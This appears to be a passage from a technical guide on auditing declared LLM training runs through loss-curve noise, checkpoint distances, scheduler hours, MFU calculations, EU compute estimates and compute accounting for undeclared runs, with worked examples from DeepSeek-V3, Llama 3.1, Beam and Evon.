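The shape of the loss curve is a poor guide to the batch size. In *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2026) trained models of up to 300 million parameters with plain gradient descent, which moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. They lowered the learning rate in some runs and raised the batch size in others, keeping the ratio of batch size to learning rate the same. The loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the sum of learning rates. A late fall in the loss could therefore come from a growing batch instead of a falling learning rate. With Muon, the curves matched when the batch size divided by the square of the learning rate was the same, so the auditor can't assume one rule for all optimizers.

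Those curves did differ when plotted against steps, so reliable step counts help. But the jitter in the logged loss is more direct evidence of batch size.

At each step, the program logs the average loss over the sequences in the batch. If the sequences are independent and their individual losses have a standard deviation of s, the average over b sequences has a standard deviation of s ÷ √b, so making the batch four times as large halves the noise.

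If s is 0.4 in the example run, a batch of 1,024 should give a jitter of 0.4 ÷ √1,024, or 0.0125. A batch of 256 would give 0.4 ÷ √256, or 0.025. A developer that trained on 256 sequences per step but declared 1,024 would have a log with twice the expected jitter. It would also have used about 262 billion tokens, not 1.05 trillion.

The auditor can measure the jitter by subtracting each step's loss from the next step's, which removes the slow downward trend, and dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2. With 1,000 consecutive steps, the result should be accurate to about 3%, so a twofold difference would be obvious. Smaller changes are harder to see, such as the 3.3% rise in jitter expected when Marin's batch shrank from 8,192 sequences to 7,680.

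The reference value, s, is fairly easy to measure. The auditor takes a checkpoint from the part of the run being checked, runs it on about a thousand sequences of the declared data, and calculates how much the loss varies between sequences. This requires access to the data but no training. The auditor needs to repeat the measurement at several points in the run, because s can change as the model learns and does change with the data mixture and sequence length.

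#### Where the calculation goes wrong

Real sequences are often not independent. If a long document fills several sequences in the same batch, their losses will be similar. Even a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of sequences would double the variance of the mean loss at a batch size of 1,024. A batch of 256 would then be only 1.6 times as noisy as one of 1,024, instead of twice as noisy.

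The program may also log something other than the loss averaged over the whole batch. If a run splits each batch of 1,024 sequences into four passes and the program logs only the last pass, the logged loss will have the jitter of a 256-sequence batch. If the program logs the loss from one GPU with four sequences, the jitter will be 16 times that of the full batch. These are ordinary programming choices, so the auditor should read the logging code before treating extra noise as evidence.

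Smoothing has the opposite effect. Bergsma and colleagues averaged their curves over 100 steps to make them readable, which cuts independent noise by a factor of ten. A smoothed log is useless for this test unless the auditor can get the original values. Smoothing is usually easy to recognise because neighbouring points share most of their data and so move together, while noise from separate batches shows no such pattern.

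Many logs also include the size of the gradient, which offers a second check. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) treats the average squared size as a fixed part plus a noise part that is inversely proportional to the batch size. Gradients from a batch of 256 should be about twice as large as those from a batch of 1,024 if noise dominates, but nearly the same size if the fixed part does. The auditor can't tell which applies without gradients from a comparable run, so this is weaker evidence than the jitter in the loss.

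The square-root rule gives no useful baseline for reinforcement learning, because batches are less uniform and the logged loss is often not a prediction error. If a log switches from regular jitter to something quite different, the change is worth asking about, but the jitter alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Learning rate and the distance between checkpoints

A large learning rate allows the weights to move further between checkpoints. With AdamW, an auditor can calculate a limit. At each step, a weight w changes by

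−η × m ÷ √v − η × λ × w

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and λ is the weight decay. If the gradient is the same at every step, m ÷ √v is one and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

Kingma and Ba (2014), who introduced the optimizer in *Adam*, therefore describe the learning rate as an approximate limit on each step. A weight's step can exceed it, for example when the gradient becomes nonzero after a long time at zero. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) proves that, leaving aside weight decay, a step can't exceed the learning rate times √((1 − β₁) ÷ (1 − β₂)), where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the two averages. With the values that Luo and colleagues used,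 0.9 and 0.95, this limit is 1.41 times the learning rate. With Kingma and Ba's suggested 0.9 and 0.999, it is ten times. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a limit on the average size of the updates over many steps, which suits a comparison of checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

Suppose that the example run used 0.9 and 0.95. Adding up the strict limit over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 gives 1,000 × 0.0003 × 1.41, or 0.42. Weight decay can add about 3% of the weight's own size. But no weight will get near this limit unless its gradient points the same way for 1,000 steps. If the gradients are mostly noise, the steps largely cancel out, and the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps:

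| Steps | Sum of learning rates | Strict limit for one weight | Typical movement if gradients are mostly noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.0095 |
| 225,000 to 226,000 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.0046 |
| 249,000 to 250,000 | 0.003 | 0.0042 | 0.0001 |

In the middle of the run, the limit is about 45 times the movement expected from noise, so a developer could have used ten times the declared learning rate and stayed well within it. The test also cannot detect a learning rate lower than declared, because it sets only an upper limit.

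The limit becomes useful near the end of the decay, however. If the last 1,000 steps ran at the full 0.0003, the typical weight would move by about 0.0095, more than twice the strict limit for a learning rate that was falling to zero. A change that large, together with no late fall in loss, would be good evidence that the declared decay never took place.

The auditor needs the checkpoints, the declared schedule, and the optimizer's settings, including any layers with their own learning rates. The calculation depends on the optimizer. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) points out that the size of AdamW's updates varies during training, and uses a related optimizer, Lion, because it allows exact control of each update's size. This makes the limit simpler to calculate for Lion, but the auditor still can't tell from it how many of the steps will cancel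 out.

### Sudden jumps between checkpoints

Comparing the intervals between checkpoints with one another is more informative than comparing each with a loose limit. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) does this with a test from earlier work. The test calculates the Euclidean distance between the weights of each pair of consecutive checkpoints, and the distances are then plotted in order to show any outliers.

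They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the distance jumped at the join. They also added undeclared data to a single interval, and either 50% more text of the same kind or just 5% computer code produced a visible spike.

The example run's 250 checkpoints would give 249 distances. The weights take up 28 GB of each 84 GB file, so the auditor has to read 7 TB but doesn't need to train anything. The auditor can compare each distance with others from the same run, so no outside reference is necessary. This comparison should allow for the learning rate schedule, because distances should be fairly steady while the learning rate is constant and then shrink as it falls. A distance late in the run can therefore be suspicious even if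 it would be normal at step 100,000.

A spike marks an interval to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause. The distance could change because of a new data mixture, a different batch size, a restart that lost the optimizer's running averages, or the averaging of several sets of weights, as Ai2 did for OLMo 2. The auditor should first check the declared settings and the job records for that interval. The auditor can then settle what remains unexplained with the other tests by Choi and colleagues, which involve checking the weights for traces of the declared data or repeating part of the training.

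The absence of a spike is much less informative. Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals. If extra data is spread evenly over the run, no interval stands out, and if undeclared data replaces declared data, the distances may not change much. Choi and colleagues also warn that a learning rate lower than reported could hide a large change.

Their full procedure relies on fixing the data in advance, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but measuring distances is still possible there. In one especially simple comparison, the developer says the model it released is the checkpoint from step 250,000. The two sets of weights should then be identical, apart from any rounding when the developer converted the file. Any other difference means something changed the model after the declared run ended.

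## Do the job durations and node counts fit the logged throughput?

The auditor compares the scheduler record's hours and nodes with the experiment log's steps and tokens by calculating how much arithmetic the declared training needs and how long the declared machines would take to do it. This is probably the most useful check that doesn't require opening a checkpoint, because the two records are usually independent. However, the calculation can easily be off by a factor of two.

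### From tokens to hours

Nearly all the work of training consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. That covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, needs about twice as much, because the program has to trace the error back to each layer's inputs as well as to its weights. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written by AI, uses this one-to-two ratio and multiplies its forward count by three. The total is six FLOP per parameter per token:

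training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers often shorten this to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the example run it gives 6 × 7 billion × 1.0486 trillion, or 4.40 × 10²² FLOP. The expected duration is then:

hours = 6ND ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed × MFU × 3,600)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second (989 teraFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. If the developer logged an MFU of 40%, each GPU did 396 teraFLOP/s of useful work, and the run needed about 30,900 GPU-hours. On 256 GPUs, that is 121 hours, or 1.74 seconds per step.

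### What each record predicts about the others

On a page about benchmarking, NVIDIA calculates throughput as sequence length times batch size, divided by step time, and duration as total tokens divided by throughput. In its example, 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens every 12.80 seconds make 161,280 tokens per second. A trillion tokens would take 71.76 days at that speed, but NVIDIA gives 71.63, so it's worth recalculating even published figures.

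The example run should have a throughput of about 2.41 million tokens per second. If the scheduler record shows 121 hours on 32 nodes, the auditor can multiply this throughput by the job's duration to get 1.05 trillion tokens, the declared total. The run must also have taken at least 120.8 hours, because it had 250,000 steps at a logged 1.74 seconds each.

Jobs take somewhat longer than their steps because they also have to start up, save checkpoints and recover from faults. The 250,000 steps of 1.74 seconds add up to about 121 hours, so a total job time of 130 hours would be unremarkable. If the jobs lasted only 100 hours in total, one of the records would have to be wrong. The GPUs could have finished the work in that time at an MFU of 48%, but the logged steps would not fit. The auditor can find this contradiction without knowing anything about the chips.

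The comparison works best one job at a time, since a surplus in one job can hide a shortfall in another. A 20-hour job can fit about 41,400 steps at 1.74 seconds each. If the log's timestamps place 60,000 steps within that job, the auditor has a specific discrepancy to ask about, even if the totals across jobs agree.

A change in node count should also change the logged step time. If a job restarts on 24 nodes instead of 32, each step should take 2.32 seconds, about a third longer, unless the batch size changed. When Marin lost a quarter of its processors and reduced its batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680, each step should have taken about 25% longer.

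Logged throughput also varies for physical reasons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, says throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. An auditor can look for a similar daily pattern in the log, though a well-cooled data center may not have one.

### What is impossible and what is only unusual

At an MFU of 100%, the example run would take 48.3 hours. If all its arithmetic used 16-bit numbers, any record of a shorter time must be wrong. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak throughput doubles to 1,979 teraFLOP/s, and the minimum falls to about 24 hours.

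| Total job time on 32 nodes | MFU against the 16-bit peak | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 242% | Impossible, even in 8-bit numbers |
| 40 hours | 121% | Impossible in 16-bit numbers, but only 60% of the 8-bit peak |
| 80 hours | 60% | Possible, but faster than well-tuned runs usually manage |
| 121 hours | 40% | Fits the declaration |
| 161 hours | 30% | Common |
| 300 hours | 16% | Slow, with room for a lot of other work |

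The practical limit on MFU is below 100%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates the H100's peak from its design: 132 processing units × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second. But a GPU slows down under heavy load to stay within its power and temperature limits. In one of the paper's tests, an H100 doing only large matrix multiplications averaged 1.352 billion cycles per second, 74% of the maximum, so it could not have exceeded 74% of its peak even if its matrix units had been busy in every cycle. An MFU of 85% on H100s would therefore be very hard to believe.

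There is no such limit at the low end. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA describe 35–50% as the healthy range, but a group of the company's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. One training run there became 2.5 times as efficient after engineers removed a leftover debugging setting.

MFU also depends on the size of the model. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports on five Romanian-first language models trained on the same four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached 12.4% MFU. The two with 1.5 and 3.2 billion reached about 51%, and the largest, with 6 billion, reached 41.8%. An auditor therefore can't assume that one model's MFU applies to another, even on identical machines.

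The test gives strong evidence against a developer that claims more training than its GPUs could have done. Because of runs like these, it gives much weaker evidence against one that did extra work, since that developer can blame slow code and the explanation is so often true.

### Why two honest MFU figures can differ

#### Attention and other extras

The 6ND rule covers only operations that involve weights. In attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, the program also multiplies values from pairs of tokens. This work grows with the sequence length. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes it in the operations per token:

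FLOP per token = 6 × (N − N_emb) + 12 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length

N_emb is the number of parameters in the input embedding, a table where the program looks up each token without any multiplication. The model in that paper has 32 layers, 32 attention heads of size 128, and sequences of 8,192 tokens. Attention adds 12.9 billion FLOP per token to the other 45.0 billion, an increase of 29%.

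If the example model had the same layers and heads, attention over its 4,096-token sequences would add 6.4 billion operations per token to the 42 billion from 6N, or 15%. A training program that counts attention would then log an MFU of 46% where 6ND gives 40%, for the same step time. Other components also add operations. In a model of 1 billion parameters, *ForgeTrain* attributes 18.3% of the operations to one extra layer that predicts further ahead.

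#### Repeated operations

To save memory, many programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Hardware FLOP utilization counts this repeated work, but MFU does not. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two FLOP to the original six, so hardware utilization can be up to a third higher than MFU. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, gives 57.8% hardware utilization and 46.2% MFU for Google's PaLM.

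If the example run repeated every forward pass and had a hardware utilization of 40%, its MFU would be 30% and it would take 161 hours. If the developer reported "40% utilization" without saying which kind, a reader who took it to mean MFU would expect the run to take about 40 hours less.

#### Number precision

Many recent runs use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers for much of their arithmetic, and the correct peak depends on the mixture. Pedersen and colleagues divide the total number of operations by the time those operations would take if each format ran at its own peak. If half of the operations used 16 bits and half used 8, the H100's effective peak would be 1,319 teraFLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks would give 1,484, which is too high because the 16-bit operations take two thirds of the time.

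In one training run on 6,144 GPUs, engineers switched from mixed formats to 16-bit numbers only. Throughput stayed roughly the same, but the logged MFU rose because it was now calculated against a lower peak. If MFU jumps while tokens per second stay flat, an auditor should first check for a change of format.

Some developers calculate utilization against the 16-bit peak whatever format they use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does this for 4-bit runs, and explains that the result measures effective training speed, not how busy the 4-bit units were. Utilization calculated this way can exceed 100%. Manufacturers' headline speeds can also mislead, because they often assume that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, which doubles the speed but doesn't apply to ordinary training.

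#### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the many blocks of weights, called experts. The N in 6ND should therefore be the number of active parameters, those that each token uses. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training and serving systems, follows this rule but uses the total parameter count if the active count is missing. For DeepSeek-V3, the first example below, that substitution would make the result 18 times too high.

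### Three published runs

#### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives all the necessary figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and its main training stage, called pretraining, used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. The 6ND rule gives 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 343 teraFLOP/s per GPU. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, explains that the H800 differs from the H100 in having slower links between GPUs and slower 64-bit arithmetic. Neither affects the 16-bit peak, so the implied MFU is 34.6%. (With the total parameter count, it would have been 628%.)

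The later paper reports two higher figures for the same model, 43.7% and 38.9%. The first counts attention between all pairs of tokens. The second counts only the half that the model needs, because each token attends only to earlier ones. These figures correspond to 432 and 385 teraFLOP/s, so half of the attention work accounts for 47 teraFLOP/s. Subtracting the other half from 385 leaves 338, which is within 2% of the 343 from the 6ND rule. All three percentages therefore describe nearly the same training speed.

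DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. Against the 8-bit peak, the implied MFU would be only about 17%.

The other figures fit too. At 272.8 billion tokens per day and 19.926 seconds per step, each step used 62.91 million tokens, which matches a batch of 15,360 sequences with 4,096 tokens each. At that daily rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the published total.

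This agreement is suspiciously close. The technical report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million, so DeepSeek most likely calculated the total from its throughput instead of adding up job records. If so, the agreement shows that DeepSeek multiplied correctly, but it isn't independent evidence of how long the GPUs ran. The run may well have lost little time, since the company reports that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but an auditor would still want the job records to confirm this.

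#### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the training compute for Meta's largest Llama 3 model as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches 6ND for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which also covers the other sizes, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model. These figures imply an MFU of 34.6%, the same as for DeepSeek-V3, but the paper reports 38–43%, depending on the stage of training.

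Two ordinary differences are enough to close the gap. First, 6ND leaves out the attention computation. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each 8,192-token sequence in this model, 9% more than 6ND. If Meta counted in a similar way, the estimate rises from 34.6% to 37.7%. Second, Meta's MFU covers only the time the GPUs were training, while the GPU-hours probably include interruptions. Meta reports an effective training time of more than 90%. At exactly 90%, the estimate rises again to 41.9%, which is inside the stated range.

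Repeated operations don't explain any of the gap between the two figures, since neither includes them. Long sequences may explain a little of it, because Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens while raising the sequence length in stages to 128K, and the attention work in that phase could raise the total by as much as 7%.

Meta analyses interruptions over a 54-day period, which is easy to mistake for the length of the whole run. On 16,384 GPUs, 54 days is 21.2 million GPU-hours, which would imply an MFU of 50%. The published GPU-hours are equivalent to 78 days on the same number of GPUs.

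The GPU-hours for the smaller models are harder to explain. If these models also trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, their GPU-hours imply an MFU of about 26% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter model. At 35% MFU, the 8-billion-parameter model would have needed about 0.6 million GPU-hours, but the page gives 1.46 million. The figures may include work other than the main training run, or the code may have been less efficient. An auditor could find out from the job records, but not from the published totals alone.

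#### Beam

Reflection released Beam in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 23.4 billion active parameters, 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, and 21.9 days of pretraining on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. The parameter and token counts imply 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. At the report's peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the implied model FLOP utilization (MFU) over the whole period is 12.8%.

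Reflection reports 21% during steady training and 18% averaged over all the steps it ran, including slow ones after restarts. It also reports that 77.0% of the time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Multiplying 18% by 77.0% gives 13.9%, so the GPUs should have processed about 8% more tokens than Reflection declared.

According to the report's timeline, the cluster "was used for other purposes" for 1.7 days. Without those days, the run lasted 20.2 days and the implied MFU rises to 13.9%, an exact match. The 77.0% figure therefore seems to refer to 20.2 days, although the report lists it beside 21.9.

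An auditor would need other records to establish what those GPUs were doing, because 1.7 days on 6,144 GPUs is about 250,000 GPU-hours, eight times as much as the entire example run. There is no sign of anything improper, and Reflection disclosed the gap itself.

We can also use the report to predict the step count and step times in the log. The first 3,547 steps used 178.53 billion tokens, or 50.3 million per step, so the full run had about 473,000 steps. Steps should have averaged 2.84 seconds overall and 2.43 seconds when training was running steadily.

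Reflection allocates 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to the main job and keeps the other eight as spares, which run lower-priority work until they are needed. An auditor who counted every GPU in those racks would get 6,912, but the main job uses 6,144.

The same approach doesn't work for Beam's reinforcement learning, which used about 10,500 GPUs for around four weeks. That is roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. About four or five GPUs generated attempts for every one that updated the weights. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, or about two FLOP per active parameter, so the auditor would need separate counts of tokens generated and tokens trained on.

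### The European Union's two estimates

Some duties under the EU's AI Act depend on how much computing went into a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate this in either of two ways:

| Method | Formula | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based | N × L × H × U | Number of GPUs, duration in seconds, peak speed, average utilization |
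| Architecture-based | 6 × P × D, for large dense language models | Parameters and training tokens |

For other kinds of model, the architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes by the operations per pass. Developers have to document their assumptions, and the true amount of compute should be within 30% of the reported estimate.

That margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, but too wide for an audit. If the true figure for the example run is 4.40 × 10²² FLOP, any estimate from 3.4 to 6.3 × 10²² would be acceptable, so two acceptable estimates could differ by a factor of almost 1.9. Thirty percent of the example run is about 9,300 GPU-hours.

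The guidelines require only one estimate, but an auditor can ask for both and compare them. The comparison is informative only if the utilization figure, U, comes from somewhere other than the token count. The training program calculates the MFU in the experiment log from the token count. If the developer uses that MFU as U, the hardware-based formula reduces to 6 × P × D, and the two estimates will agree however long the jobs ran.

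An assumed utilization is also unreliable. In one of its examples, the European Commission uses 50% to convert 370,000 H100 GPU-hours into 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 35% implied by DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, the result would be 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer also can't use the "GPU utilization" that common monitoring tools display, because it measures the share of time in which the GPU was doing anything at all. It can be close to 100% when MFU is 40%.

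The two estimates also need to cover the same work. The guidelines allow developers to leave out repeated operations, evaluations and failed experiments, but the declared total includes the computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discarded. A correct declaration can therefore be higher or lower than the sum of the job records.

### Measuring utilization without the training program

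GPU counters can provide an independent value for U. Pedersen and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the share of cycles in which the matrix units were active by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. The cluster's operator can collect both readings with its own monitoring software, without changing the training program or knowing anything about the model.

Across 608 training jobs on H100s, the averages of this measure and the logged MFU were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for a given job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. For jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the typical difference was under five points. The method is therefore accurate enough to catch a large discrepancy in a large job, but it is not much use for a small job.

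Comparing logged model FLOPs utilization (MFU) with hardware counters has exposed several honest mistakes. One job on 288 GPUs logged an MFU of 54.3%, but the counters gave 25.6%. The training program had assumed that the model's experts were larger than they were, and the corrected MFU was 18.5%. Another program treated every layer as the same type and logged 24.5% where the counters gave 15.6%. In a third case, the log gave 26% and the counters gave 34%. When the logged MFU and the counters disagree, the auditor should check the program's formula before suspecting the developer.

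The counters are most useful when a run took longer than expected. Suppose the example run's jobs lasted 161 hours instead of 121, and the developer blames slow code. If that is true, the counters should average around 30%. An average of 40% would mean the GPUs did a third more arithmetic than the declared tokens required. Repeating every forward pass would account for exactly that much, so the auditor should check whether the configuration saved with the checkpoints had this setting turned on. If it was off, about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP would need another explanation.

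Reinforcement learning could still be hard to detect from counter readings, because generating text one token at a time is usually limited by the speed of the GPU's memory and leaves the matrix units idle much of the time. A job that spent its extra 40 hours generating attempts could have readings similar to those of a job that was simply slow.

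## Can the records reveal computing that nobody declared?

Every test so far starts from a run the developer chose to show, so all of them could miss a second run on the same machines. The auditor can look for one with compute accounting, which starts from everything the cluster did.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into AI hardware, uses compute accounting to support a negative claim. A developer that wants to prove it never trained a model above some size shows what all its workloads were, and that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same argument in chip-hours. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the auditor checks the registry, and the developer then shows that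 too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The number of chip-hours needed depends on the violation, and is very small for some kinds of reinforcement learning.

### Adding up the hours

The total should start from an inventory of machines, because a list of jobs leaves out anything that ran outside the scheduler. Suppose the regulator asks about the week of the example run. The cluster's 256 GPUs had 43,008 GPU-hours available that week, and the scheduler record shows 38,400 allocated across all users. The other 4,608 should have been idle or under repair, and the operator's power readings and health checks should be consistent with that.

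At the logged MFU of 40%, the declared run accounts for 30,900 of the allocated hours. At the same efficiency, the remaining 7,500 hours could supply about 1.07 × 10²² FLOP, or about a quarter of the declared run's compute.

But the 40% comes from the experiment log, which the developer's own staff can change. If the true MFU was 50%, the run needed only 24,700 GPU-hours, and 13,700 are unexplained. If it was 32%, there is nothing to explain:

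| True MFU | GPU-hours the declared run needed | Unexplained GPU-hours | Extra training they could hold at the same MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.2% | 38,400 | 0 | None |
| 35% | 35,300 | 3,100 | 9% of the declared run |
| 40% | 30,900 | 7,500 | 24% |
| 45% | 27,500 | 10,900 | 40% |
| 50% | 24,700 | 13,700 | 55% |
| 60% | 20,600 | 17,800 | 86% |

Every row fits the same scheduler record and declared model. Within the 35–50% efficiency range that NVIDIA considers healthy, the estimate of unexplained time varies from 3,100 to 13,700 hours, so the assumed efficiency affects the estimate more than anything in the job records. A developer hiding a run would want the auditor to believe that efficiency was low, but an honest developer could also report low efficiency because their code was slow.

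### Three ways to do the subtraction

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out three options for compute accounting. They were intended for clusters of thousands of chips and agreements between rival states, but the arithmetic is the same for one company.

| Option | How the auditor measures the total | How much the declared work accounts for |
|---|---|---|
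| Chip-hours | Count the hours in which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak speed per hour × an assumed high MFU) |
| Hardware operations | Estimate operations from physical measurements, such as power | Declared operations × an allowed ratio of hardware operations to model operations |
| Physical signatures | Count the hours in which chips were active | Hours in which the measurements match a verified workload |

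The main weakness is that there is no simple way to tell how fast an AI chip is computing, even with physical measurements. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the program. The example run would take 90 times as many GPU-hours at 1% utilization as at 90%.

#### Assuming a high MFU

In the chip-hours option, the auditor ignores the developer's stated efficiency and assumes a high one, so the developer can't gain hidden capacity by running faster than it admits. With an assumed MFU of 50%, the auditor would credit the example run with 24,700 GPU-hours, whatever its real speed.

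This is unfair to honest developers whose true MFU is below the assumed one, because the method accounts for only a share of their hours equal to the true MFU divided by the assumed MFU. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining ran at about 35% MFU, so the method would account for only 69% of its 2.664 million GPU-hours. The remaining 820,000 or so, more than 26 times the total for the example run, would look unexplained.

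Baker and colleagues suggest choosing an MFU that similar work on similar clusters has reached, instead of a large overestimate. The auditor's side could also help the developer reach it, perhaps with compensation. Both measures would reduce false alarms, but the figure would still be inexact.

#### Measuring the operations

In the hardware-operations option, the auditor multiplies the chips' energy use by the number of operations they perform per joule, which removes the need to guess the MFU. But the energy per operation varies too, depending on the number format, the values in the calculation, the clock speed and the cooling.

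The auditor must also decide how much repeated work to allow. If the example run repeated every forward pass, an auditor who allowed for no repetition would find a surplus equal to a third of the declared run, even though the developer had hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers agree in advance not to exceed a set ratio. They add that banning repetition would make training much less efficient.

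Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs to calculate how much hidden work a power meter could miss. Even a perfect meter could miss hidden work equal to up to 1.16 times what the chip could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a format that the chip processes faster. This upper bound combines several worst-case assumptions that may not be possible together. The team also ran pairs of workloads that drew the same total energy, and in one pair the extra work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

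The bound falls to 0.059 under much stricter conditions, which include re-running the declared work at a known clock speed and assuming the hidden work resembles two AI workloads the team measured. Kimpson and colleagues say no method for establishing the clock speed is ready to use.

Even 0.059 is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is a share of peak capacity, and real training uses well under half of that. If the A100 figure held for the example's H100s, 5.9% of the peak capacity of 38,400 GPU-hours would be 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 18% of the declared run.

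#### Matching signatures

In the third option, the auditor records how power, current or data traffic varies over time during each permitted workload, then accepts only the chip-hours that match those patterns. This method doesn't need an MFU, and it suits the regulator's question better than the other two because it depends on the kind of work the chips did. Baker and colleagues warn that someone might imitate an expected signature while using fewer chip-hours, and they call for tests of whether this is practical.

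### What reinforcement learning does to the ratios

In reinforcement learning, writing the attempts takes most of the time, which drives up the GPU-hours per step.

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, give unusually complete figures for Evon, a model that the Indian company Gnani.AI built by training an NVIDIA model further:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Steps | GPU-hours per step |
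|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pretraining | 25,147 | 58,084 | 0.43 |
| Pretraining on long documents | 4,977 | 372 | 13.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 | 40 | 19.1 |

The broad pretraining figures are consistent with one another. At a median of 6.05 seconds per step on 256 GPUs, 58,084 steps would take 24,989 GPU-hours, within 1% of the recorded total.

A reinforcement-learning step used 44 times as many GPU-hours as a step of broad pretraining. An auditor should look into a ratio that high, but it doesn't prove undeclared computing, because a pretraining step on long documents used 31 times as many. The long-document steps used more because each processed 268 million tokens instead of 16.8 million. Per billion tokens, the two pretraining stages are much closer, at 50 GPU-hours for long documents and 26 for broad pretraining. The auditor therefore needs the batch size as well as the step count.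 For reinforcement learning, the token count should also include the attempts that Evon's program, like Olmo 3's, discarded.

#### Where the hours go

*History Rhymes* (2025), which describes a system for speeding up reinforcement learning, reports that generating attempts of up to 16,000 tokens took 91% of training time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95%. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 86.6% of the step time in a 300-step run on a 30-billion-parameter model.

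One reason is that a step's generation can't finish before its longest attempt does. In *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), where attempts were limited to about 16,000 tokens, the longest took 157 seconds at 102 tokens per second and 446 seconds at 36. A version of the training that reused stored attempts took only 110 seconds for a whole step, including 79 for the update.

Meanwhile, GPUs with shorter attempts finish early and sit idle. In one step that *History Rhymes* examines, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Even the busy GPUs do little arithmetic, because memory speed limits them.

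Suppose a reinforcement-learning job on the example cluster reaches 40% of peak speed during updates and 2% while generating. (Both numbers are invented but lie within the range that Baker and colleagues give.) If generation takes 86.6% of the time, the job averages about 7% of peak. The unexplained 7,500 GPU-hours would then account for only about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4% of the declared run's total.

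So the same hidden job uses many GPU-hours but performs relatively few operations. A 4% surplus of operations would fall within the 18% margin from the power-meter calculation. An auditor looking for reinforcement learning should therefore ask for an account of the GPU-hours first and use FLOP as a secondary check.

#### How small a run can be

Counting GPU-hours doesn't solve the problem if the run is short. Evon's reinforcement learning used 763 GPU-hours, about 1.4% of the total that Raj and colleagues list for the released model. One of the four training tasks was to act as a workplace assistant, scored on making a correct series of tool calls. This is a modest version of the agent training that worries the regulator.

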